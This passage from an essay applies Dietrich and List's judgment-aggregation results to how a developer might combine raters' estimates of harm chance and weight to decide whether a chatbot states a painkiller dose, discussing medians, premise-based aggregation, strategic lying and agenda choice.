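| B | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| C | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Median | 1% | 20 | 2 |

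Each rater's figures are consistent, but the medians are not. Multiplying the median chance, 1 per cent, by the median weight, 20, gives a score of 0.2, but the median score is 2. The chatbot should state the dose if the score is 0.2 and refuse if it is 2.

Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond the median. When three or more questions are connected in this way, no method can meet six reasonable conditions at once: it accepts any consistent answers, always gives a consistent result, treats people equally, is neutral between rival sets of answers, settles each question using only the answers to that question, and keeps its result if one more person comes to agree with it.

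One solution is to stop requiring that each question be settled separately. The group chooses some questions as premises, takes the median answer to each, and calculates the other answers from those. In the painkiller case, the premises would be the chance of harm and its weight, so the chatbot would state the dose.

The case for the median differs between the two premises. For the chance of harm, Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to show that larger groups tend to give more accurate medians when people judge independently and are more often competent than misled. That argument works only if there is a true answer, so it doesn't apply to the weight. The case for using the median there is democratic, because with an odd number of people, it is the only figure that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low.

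The median also handles extreme answers better than the average. A rater who thinks a chatbot must never contribute to an overdose gives that harm infinite weight, which makes the average infinite but counts as only one high answer in the median. C also can't raise the median by claiming a weight of 2,000 instead of 200.

C could still change the verdict by lying about the chance of harm. If C reported 10 per cent instead of 1, the median would become 10 per cent, the score would be 2 and the chatbot would refuse. This doesn't contradict Dietrich and List, who claim only that the method protects each premise, because C's lie moves the estimate away from what C believes. But raters who care more about the verdict than the estimate have a reason to lie, so the developer shouldn't take its estimate of harm from people who also vote on the rule, unless it can check their accuracy.

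The result also depends on which questions the developer treats as premises. With these three raters, a developer that wants the chatbot to state the dose can get that result by combining chances and weights separately, and one that wants a refusal can get it by having the raters vote on the verdict. The developer should therefore commit to a method before it sees anyone's estimates.
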